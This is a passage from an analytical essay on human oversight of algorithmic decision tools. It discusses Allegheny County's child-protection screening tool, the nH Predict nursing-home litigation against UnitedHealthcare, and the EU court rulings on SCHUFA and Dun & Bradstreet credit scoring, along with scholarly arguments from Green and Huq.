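Michigan's fraud investigators, by contrast, often had no reliable second source, only wage figures that already contained the averaging error.

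### Race, poverty and the county's defence

Critics have worried that the tool would increase investigations of Black and poor families. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a local website, lists critiques by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, as well as an Associated Press report that the Justice Department was scrutinising the tool.

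De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find that the tool had widened the racial gap in investigations. After the launch, the share of calls that screeners investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Screeners were also no more willing to override a high score for families in richer neighbourhoods. Cheng and colleagues' research on the same county suggests that screeners' overrides reduced the racial disparity that the tool would have produced alone. In Kentucky, by contrast, discretion widened the racial gap, so giving officials the final say does not have a predictable effect on racial equality.

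These findings are about disparities in who gets investigated. They don't show that the families needed investigating or that the records behind the scores were fair. A stable gap could reflect a bias that predates the county's software.

Allegheny County replies that the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county cites outside evaluations and an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. In late 2026 the page still describes the tool as in use and says the county has advised other places considering similar tools.

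### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) thinks that defences like the county's are backwards. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 are based on the assumption that a person can catch the machine's mistakes.

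Green argues that most research contradicts this. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. The job is also basically contradictory, because agencies adopt an algorithm when they think it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

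He concludes that requiring human oversight makes flawed tools look safe. It also lets agencies and vendors advertise the algorithm as better than people, then point to the people overseeing it when someone questions the algorithm. If the algorithm fails, the official who used it takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

The bail studies support much of Green's first argument because judges often disagreed with the tools in the wrong cases, not because they deferred too much. Kentucky's judges rejected the default most of the time, and the Dane County judge disagreed with the PSA in about a quarter of cases even after seeing it. Citron's claim that there is little meaningful difference between a system that suggests and one that decides therefore doesn't describe these officials. But the Dane County results also suggest that removing the judge would have led to more unnecessary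 cash bail, and Green does not propose full automation.

The child-protection study is harder to reconcile with his argument, and he gives it only half a sentence. In that study, trained officials corrected a real tool in difficult cases. Together with the success of the best bail judges, this suggests that overrides help when the person has relevant information that the software lacks and knows how to use it. The person also needs permission to act on that information. An employer can take this permission away in practice by tying staff targets to a prediction, as in a US health-insurance case.

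That is still a limited defence of oversight. The Allegheny fault was a mistake in reading data, and screeners could compare the result with the correct records. A flaw in the model's design would be harder to catch. If the model treated a mother's past use of public mental-health care as a sign of danger, a screener who checked the data system would find that she had used it, which would seem to confirm the score. Nothing in the file would prompt the screener to question whether treatment indicates danger.

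Green's second argument therefore partly holds. The county has claimed that the tool has few unintended harms because its workers are willing to use their discretion. De-Arteaga and colleagues provide support for this where a score is wrong because of missing data, but much less where the score is too high, and almost none where the model rests on a bad assumption. An agency that cites its staff's discretion as a general answer to criticism claims more than the evidence shows.

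But an algorithm that is too unreliable to decide alone can still be useful to someone with other information, so Green goes too far when he says an agency should improve or abandon any algorithm it would not trust without frequent overrides. Allegheny's screeners overrode a third of the "mandatory" labels, and a larger share of investigations still led to help for a family than before.

His proposed remedy is more convincing. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. Allegheny could not have produced such evidence in 2016, because its best evidence came from an accident after the launch. To get some earlier, an agency can show staff the score in a random half of cases, as the Dane County court did, and find out whether their decisions improve before it relies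 on them to correct the machine.

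## A length-of-stay prediction in US health insurance

Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County could override a high score if a supervisor agreed. Staff who review nursing-home stays for the insurer UnitedHealthcare allegedly had much less freedom, because managers judged them by how closely patients' stays matched a computer's prediction. The company replies that the software only helps people plan care and that physicians decide what the insurance covers. Both accounts could be partly true, because a physician may sign every refusal even if the reviewers' target largely determines which cases reach the physician and when.

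The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old member from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over the software, nH Predict.

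### From a prediction to a notice

UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company, describes the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). For a patient already in a nursing facility, it works roughly like this:

1. nH Predict compares the patient with similar past patients. It estimates how many days the stay will last, how much the patient will recover and how much help they will need afterwards.
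2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help set dates for reviewing the stay.
3. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may not refuse coverage.
4. The medical director, a physician, decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria.
5. If the answer is no, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage.

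A company called naviHealth began reviewing stays for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it the following year. It employs about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth says that the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse coverage, and that the coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the review dates.

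On this account, the software's prediction is only ever a suggestion. It helps with planning, because a coordinator who knows in the first week that a patient will probably go home in the third can arrange home care and order safety equipment in time. The insurer also has to end some stays, because Medicare pays for a nursing facility only while the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it anywhere else. A patient who would prefer to stay longer may not qualify.

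Nursing-home patients see very little of this process. Under federal rules, they get the detailed explanation of why their coverage is ending only after they appeal, whereas *Goldberg* requires that welfare recipients get the reasons in time to decide whether to contest the decision.

### What past stays can show

The prediction rests on the assumption that the length of past stays shows how much care people need. Potter puts the database at about six million patients, enough to estimate an average very precisely. But a stay can end because the patient has recovered, because a daughter has moved in to help, or because the insurer has stopped paying. The number of days alone doesn't distinguish patients who went home well from those who went home too early.

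Even a correct average is a poor limit on how long an insurer pays for care. Suppose that three similar patients need 10, 20 and 30 days of care. A tool that predicts 20 days for each of them is right on average. If the insurer stops paying on day 20, the first patient leaves on day 10 as before, but the third loses 10 days of needed care, and the average stay falls to 16.7 days. If those stays then go into the database, the tool will predict 16.7 days for the next three patients. If those patients have the same needs and the insurer stops paying at that point, the average falls again, to 14.4 days, although nobody has recovered any faster.

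Whether anything like this has happened at naviHealth depends on how staff use the prediction and which stays the company adds to its data. A planner who treats 20 days as a rough guide does not harm the third patient.

### A target of one per cent

Potter, drawing on reporting by the health news site STAT, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that those who missed it risked discipline. The plaintiffs allege that employees had to follow the tool under threat of dismissal. UnitedHealth denies this allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

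One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The predictions add up to 1,000 days, and the target allows 10 more. If one patient needs 12 extra days, the coordinator will miss the target unless other patients leave earlier than predicted.

The coordinator can't refuse coverage herself, but she can try to meet the target by scheduling reviews close to the predicted date and referring borderline patients to a medical director instead of approving another week. The director sees only referred cases, each of which a colleague who knows the patient chose not to approve. He may still examine the records carefully and approve the stay. If directors did that often, the target would have had little effect on patients. The share of referrals they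 approved before and after the target took effect would be good evidence of who was really deciding.

Houston's school district put its principals in a similar position by evaluating them on how many low-scoring teachers left. Disagreeing with the software counted against employees in both cases, so neither employer had to forbid it. The coordinator also talks to the family, which makes her a likely moral crumple zone if they blame somebody for the result.

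A target like this would also make it unreliable to check the prediction against what happened, because staff would be changing the outcomes to fit the forecast. If they keep stays within 1% of the forecast, it will look almost perfectly accurate, even if it is far too short. ICE, by contrast, lowered its override rate by changing its software to suit its supervisors.

### The rise in denials

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve care before it begins, at the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. According to the American Hospital Association (2024), all three refused requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) far more often than other requests between 2019 and 2022. Axios (2024) reported that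 UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose every year as it automated its process. A judge in the Lokken case later cited the Senate report as showing that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict.

The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the prediction caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare adopted a new tool along with a new reviewing company, which brought its own staff and training. The Senate figures also cover permission to begin care, while a predicted length of stay matters most once the patient is in the facility. UnitedHealth says medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse a prior authorisation. It also says coordinators haven't used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023, which implies that they did before.

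Comparing denials across types of facility could help separate the tool's effect from that of the company's general strictness. According to UnitedHealth, naviHealth also reviews stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, but does not use nH Predict for them. If denials rose just as fast there as in skilled nursing facilities, the prediction probably wasn't the main cause.

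### Two appeals in a thousand

Headlines about nH Predict often give it a "90% error rate". The number comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans.

Even if the figure is right, it describes very few patients. Potter reports that the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about 2 appeals per 1,000 denials, and we can infer almost nothing from them about the other 998.

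When patients appeal only a few denials, the results can't establish the insurer's overall error rate. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 and win 18, and every appeal is decided correctly. If all the denials that patients didn't appeal were correct, the insurer was wrong in 18 cases, or 0.18%. If they were all wrong, the error rate is 99.98%.

The people who appeal are not a random sample either. Families with a strong case and a supportive doctor are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But the sickest patients, who may have the strongest claims, can be too ill to do so or have nobody to do it for them.

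A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. The patient may have sent in better records, or the insurer may prefer to give way. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, points out that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal of a prior authorisation, the case can go to an independent reviewer. Losing there harms the plan's star rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to pay those who appeal. That explanation fits prior authorisation better than the end of a nursing-home stay, where the first appeal already goes to an outside organisation. It also reflects poorly on the insurer, which would profit by refusing many people and paying the few who object.

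The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative because more people appealed. Potter reports that in 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorisations, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. So at least 9.6% of all the refusals were reversed, but it is unknown how many of the roughly 88% that weren't appealed would have been reversed on appeal.

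To measure the real error rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, and have independent clinicians review the full medical records without knowing what the tool predicted. A sample of 400 would give the rate to within about five percentage points. Appeals alone can't provide such an estimate, however many there are. The Inspector General of the US health department published a study of this kind in 2022, using denials from one week in June 2019. Its physicians found that 13% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied met Medicare's rules. The study covered all types of care, and the denials came a month before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so it gives no error rate for the tool, but it shows that such a rate can be measured by reviewing case files.

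nH Predict predicts a number of days and doesn't issue denials, so the error rate of denials would still not be its error rate. Testing its influence on denials would require a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

### A promise in the policy documents

Unlike a welfare agency, a private insurer doesn't owe its members constitutional due process, so the Lokken plaintiffs relied on state law and their contracts. They filed the case in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that decided which parts of the case could continue.

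Tunheim first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue. Medicare has four levels of appeal, which people must normally complete before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. They alleged that UnitedHealthcare issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final level, so that hardly any case could reach a judge. At this stage Tunheim had to assume that the allegations were true. If they were, further appeals would be futile, so he let the plaintiffs skip them.

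He then dismissed five of their seven claims because federal law pre-empted, or displaced, the state laws behind them. Federal standards already govern how a Medicare Advantage insurer decides what to cover, so a court can't judge under state law whether using nH Predict was reasonable, which is what most people thought the case was about.

The two remaining claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. They survived because UnitedHealthcare promised in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions on members' care. A court can rule on that promise just by comparing what the company wrote with what it did.

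This protection is fragile because the insurer chose those words and could presumably write a future policy that mentions software. The promise is also vague. Coordinators are clinical staff and medical directors are physicians, so if people with those titles approved or refused every stay, UnitedHealthcare can argue that it kept the promise. The plaintiffs have to show that the staff weren't really making the decisions, which requires evidence about how managers treated them.

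### Staff incentives without the source code

They got much of what they asked for in March 2026, when Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers the following:

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | The tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
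| Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, back to November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth | The company's general revenue and profits |
| Its AI Review Board's oversight of the tool | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The company must also identify the coordinators and medical directors who were involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

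Houston's teachers needed to see the calculation to contest their scores. In Lokken, the source code would show how the tool arrived at 20 days, but not whether a coordinator could safely ignore the number. Her performance review is better evidence of that. But without the data the judge refused, the plaintiffs will find it hard to show whether shortened stays feed back into later predictions, and the assumption that past stays show what patients need may never be tested at trial. The judge also refused documents about the facilities where naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. She considered them irrelevant to the contract claims, but they might have provided a useful comparison.

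The plaintiffs now argue, among other things, that members' premiums were too high because they paid for a review process they didn't get (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth sought to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a regulator-approved price. The plaintiffs reply that they accept the price but object to the missing service. On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed the company to add this defence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026) and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

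No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced anyone's judgement, or whether the plaintiffs may represent other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and required the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. The September hearing reopened the timetable, so both dates may be delayed. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

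### Rules about who may refuse

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, addresses the question that Tunheim could not consider. Health insurers may use software to review requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may make those decisions, after considering the patient's own history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The software also may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

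The first rule, that a physician must decide, would change little at naviHealth if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, since only physicians refuse coverage there already. The rule also does little if the physician spends almost no time on each case. Potter describes a complaint alleging that a system at another insurer, Cigna, let doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. California's requirement to consider each patient's circumstances should rule that out. The ban on relying solely on group data comes closer to addressing the problem with a length-of-stay prediction. The law doesn't address targets under which staff are punished for departing from the software.

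It probably doesn't protect Medicare Advantage members in any case. Three of the patients in the Lokken case lived in California, and Tunheim dismissed their claims under the state's older insurance and competition laws because federal standards already covered the subject. Claims under a newer state law on how insurers make coverage decisions would presumably be dismissed for the same reason.

Those members depend on federal rules that require an insurer to consider a patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. That condition is as easy to meet here as it was in Loomis's sentencing, and the guidance doesn't apply to the coordinator who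 sent the file to a medical director because of a target. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that the Senate staff recommended going further, with audits when an insurer's denial rate rises sharply and regulations to limit the influence of predictive tools on human reviewers.

CMS has also brought software into traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorisation. Potter counts fewer than 400,000 such reviews there in 2023, about one for every hundred people, compared with almost two per member in Medicare Advantage. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR) started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the model, technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may recommend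 against payment, and the provider may resubmit the request.

CMS has good reasons to check these treatments. It says Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase that is hard to explain by a rise in the number of wounds. WISeR excludes emergency care and treatments that would be dangerous to delay, so wrongly refusing a treatment should usually do less harm than sending a frail patient home from a nursing facility.

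The weak point is that CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for care they have judged inappropriate, adjusted for the quality of their work. If the share were 10% (an invented figure), a company reviewing a $5,000 operation would earn $500 if it refused and the refusal stood, and nothing if it approved. The clinician who signs the refusal works for that company. The alleged pressure at naviHealth came from a manager's target, while in WISeR it starts with the contract. Requiring a human to make the final recommendation doesn't remove either source of pressure.

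The quality adjustments could offset this if they penalise wrong refusals heavily enough, but a count of successful appeals would miss patients who gave up. CMS would have to ask clinicians with no stake in the savings to review a random sample of refusals and approvals. Otherwise a wrongly refused operation would appear in the programme's accounts as money saved.

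## A German credit score that European law treats as a decision

UnitedHealth controls both the software that predicts nursing-home stays and the staff who review them. In consumer credit, one company often calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with this problem in two cases. It ruled in 2023 that a company can make a decision about someone just by producing a score, and in 2025 that such a company must explain the result in terms the person can understand.

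### A loan refused on a number

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. Its score estimates how likely someone is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. The score is based on the assumption that people who share certain characteristics will behave alike, as the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people share an applicant's characteristics and 940 of them would repay. All of them get a score of 94%, and a bank that requires 95% refuses them all. This may make financial sense for the bank. If one default costs as much as the bank earns on 19 good loans, the 60 defaults would wipe out the profit on 1,140 good loans, but only 940 people would repay. Those 940 people are refused loans they would have repaid because they resemble the 60 who would default. They can do little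 about it without knowing which characteristics put them in the group.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal what went into the score or how much each item counted, which it considered trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

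In October 2018 she complained to the data-protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's scoring fell under the EU's rule on automated decisions.

### What Article 22 prohibits

That rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018. It covers a case that meets three conditions:

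- there is a decision about a person;
- the decision is based "solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, the automatic evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour;
- it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A decision can be solely automated even if an employee gave it a routine sign-off. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the result. A legal effect is a change to someone's rights, as when an agency cancels a benefit. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of decisions that Article 22 covers.

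The CJEU read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, although the text describes the protection as a "right", which could mean that a person has to invoke it. A company or agency may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion.

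These safeguards are weaker than those in *Goldberg* in their timing. An American welfare agency must hold a hearing before it stops someone's aid, while Article 22 does not require a human to step in before an automated refusal takes effect.

### How a score becomes a decision

The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023, in what Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. It went through the three conditions in turn:

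1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its introductory text includes "a measure" that significantly affects someone. The Court thought this broad enough to cover the calculation of a person's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically from personal data, which is profiling.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the person significantly.

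The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Because the Court looked for automation in SCHUFA's calculation rather than in the bank's procedure, having a bank employee sign every refusal doesn't take the score outside Article 22. The employee's involvement matters only if they sometimes reach a different result.

Under a narrower reading, applicants would generally have had no company both obliged and able to explain their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have explained the score but would have had no duty to do so. The bank might have had the duty if its own process was automated, but it generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. If the bank had put an employee at the end of the process, possibly neither company would have owed an explanation. To prevent this, the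 Court counted the score as a decision, although a probability isn't one in ordinary speech. The distinction makes little practical difference to an applicant whom nearly every bank will now refuse.

The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. The case before it was easy because a low score almost always led to a refusal. Suppose that another bank refuses 70 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but 60 of those 70 earn too little to qualify whatever their score. The score then decided only 10 cases, although the refusal rate suggests heavy reliance. A more useful measure is how many results would change if the same people had better scores, but an outsider can't work that out from the refusal rate. Wisconsin's judges face a similar difficulty in telling whether a risk score was "determinative".

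SCHUFA may not know whether its score counts as a decision, because the same score could be a decision when it goes to one bank and only information when it goes to another. A scoring company can ask its customers to promise that they will consider other factors, but the promise doesn't show whether they actually do.

Little of the ruling's reasoning depends on credit, so a company that scores job applicants or prospective tenants would be in much the same position as SCHUFA if its clients rejected nearly everyone with a low score.

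### The explanation owed for a €10 phone contract

The SCHUFA ruling made clear that a scoring company can owe people an explanation, but did not specify what the explanation must contain. A case from Vienna brought that question to the CJEU. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

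The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information indicating that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. CK asked the city authorities in Vienna to enforce the judgment. They refused, saying the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling.

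She went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed to know which of her data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

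The CJEU took a different approach, reasoning that people must be able to understand an explanation because its main purpose is to let them respond to the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if the system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

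Suppose that, under a simple invented scoring rule, the phone operator requires 500 points and CK has 470. Two facts would help her much more than a page of coefficients: another year at the same address would have brought her to 480, and without one unpaid bill she would have had 530. She could then check whether the bill was really hers.

The company still chooses which changes to mention, and CK could not tell from such an account whether it had added up her points correctly. A judge let the Houston teachers' due process claim go ahead because they had no way to check the arithmetic. The CJEU did not give CK a way to do so, but it held that she could obtain the credit profile the company had actually sent to the phone operator. If the profile differed from what the company had told her, the company would have to explain why.

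A plain explanation can also expose mistakes that a correct calculation would hide, such as the omission of diabetes from the Arkansas home-care formula.

### Who sees the trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK any more. The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled this out because the interests must be weighed case by case.

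SCHUFA could therefore no longer end the discussion with OQ by calling its weightings secret. The American rulings on Loomis and the Houston teachers created no comparable procedure.

The European procedure is slow, though, and it needs officials who can understand a scoring model. CK won a final judgment in 2019, but in February 2025 the CJEU was still advising the Vienna court on what the company had to tell her. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the decision in her dispute remained with the national court.

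Her right to an explanation also depends on whether the score counts as a decision, the question in SCHUFA, because the GDPR guarantees information about a system's logic only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If the phone operator had treated the score as a minor factor, Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that it did not owe her this information.

### Huq's alternative to a human decision

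OQ and CK both went to court mainly to get information rather than to have a human decide, although Article 22 treats human involvement as a central safeguard. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that the law has chosen the wrong remedy. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes mostly about government decisions, but the argument also applies to credit.

He accepts that software is unsuitable for moral judgements, for working out causes and for predictions without enough good data. For predictions that people and software can both make, he reads the evidence as favouring software, and he thinks that adding a person afterwards often makes the results worse. One of his examples is the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple points-based method that judges had to follow until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply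 and almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. (Bail judges who override risk scores have a similarly poor record.)

The best-known argument on the other side rests on a story that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who was then denied housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that if Taylor can appeal, so can people the software correctly refused. Some of them will persuade the reviewer to overturn a correct decision, and people with money or education may be more likely to appeal than people with a good case.

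Whether appeals reduce mistakes depends on who appeals and how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Eighty of those 100 appeal, as do 200 of the people refused correctly, and the reviewer gets 80% of each group's appeals right. She approves 64 of the wrongly refused people and 40 of the correctly refused ones. That leaves 36 wrong refusals and adds 40 wrong approvals, so the number of mistakes falls from 100 to 76. But if 400 correctly refused people appeal, she wrongly approves 80 of them, and the total rises to 116.

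This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but refusing housing to someone who qualifies could do far more harm than giving it to someone who narrowly doesn't. Huq replies that wrong approvals have victims too, such as the needier family that would otherwise have got the home. He is right that supporters of human review tend to leave these people out, but knowing that both mistakes have victims isn't enough to decide which is worse.

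Huq tentatively proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* instead of a right to a human decision. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, about 94% of the people who get a score of 94% do repay. Huq uses the term more broadly, requiring that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require of it.

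Such a right would have helped many people in Arkansas, where one correction to the software could have restored hours to everyone with the same condition. It would also help people who never appeal. But industry standards offer weak protection if the whole industry makes the same mistake, and even a well-calibrated system can be wrong about one person. If CK's file contains somebody else's unpaid bill, her score will be wrong even if the model is excellent. The rights to an explanation and to contest a decision are meant to let her find the bill and have it removed. A law could require both remedies, since they deal with different errors.

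### Dignity and the chance to be heard

Some defenders of human decisions argue that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, even if the result stays the same, because excluding them treats them as objects. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw writes that we need to explain and justify our actions, and thinks that losing the chance to do so damages our self-worth.

Huq doubts a human decision is necessarily more dignified. A hurried official may dislike you, or air your failings in front of strangers. He suggests that people on welfare, who often face stigma, might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them, and he points to users of an automated therapist who found it easier to talk to for that reason. He also thinks the wish for a human decision-maker may be a matter of taste that our children won't share.

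These are good reasons not to force human review on anyone, but weaker reasons against letting people request it, since a person who finds the machine less humiliating can choose not to.

T.R.S. Allan makes a more fundamental argument. He connects fair procedure with treating people as equal citizens who bear moral responsibility, and thinks the law's claim to their allegiance depends on it. On this view, a state that never listens to someone has less right to expect obedience, however accurate its software is. Huq says in a footnote that he may have no complete answer. He is not convinced that a state must involve people personally in its decisions to be legitimate, but he offers no full theory of legitimacy of his own. Allan's argument is about states, so it supports a hearing before a welfare agency more clearly than one before a phone company.

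A more practical argument for a hearing is that people know things about their own lives that no database contains. Huq doesn't deny this, but he thinks reviewers will often fail to tell true stories from false ones. Their success depends largely on what they can check. Allegheny County's call screeners caught many faulty scores because they could open the original records. A bank employee who can look at OQ's payslips and the disputed entries might do the same, but one who sees only the score has nothing to compare it with.

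The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have also found that people are more willing to obey the law after officials have treated them fairly and listened to them, although later researchers have questioned the evidence. If the effect is real, a hearing does some good even for people who lose. The effect could also tempt an agency to offer hearings that soothe people but never change anything.

### Changes in Germany, the EU and the UK

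After the SCHUFA ruling, the Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law authorised the company's scoring. The only provision that might have done so was paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores based on addresses alone. The court had serious doubts about the paragraph because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU noted that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition in Article 22 if the paragraph was invalid. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new paragraph, 37a, that would have covered the creation of scores and banned the use of addresses and social-media data. The bill lapsed when an early election ended the parliament's term.

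In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which is meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would list the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. The three circumstances would stay the same, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter for credit because bank staff can assess loan applications, so a lender may struggle to show under the present wording that automation is necessary.

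National governments seemed unwilling to go that far. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, no longer appeared to include the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The two will then negotiate a final text with the Commission, and the Commission's wording could still be restored.

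The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has loosened the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers may further define meaningful human involvement in regulations.

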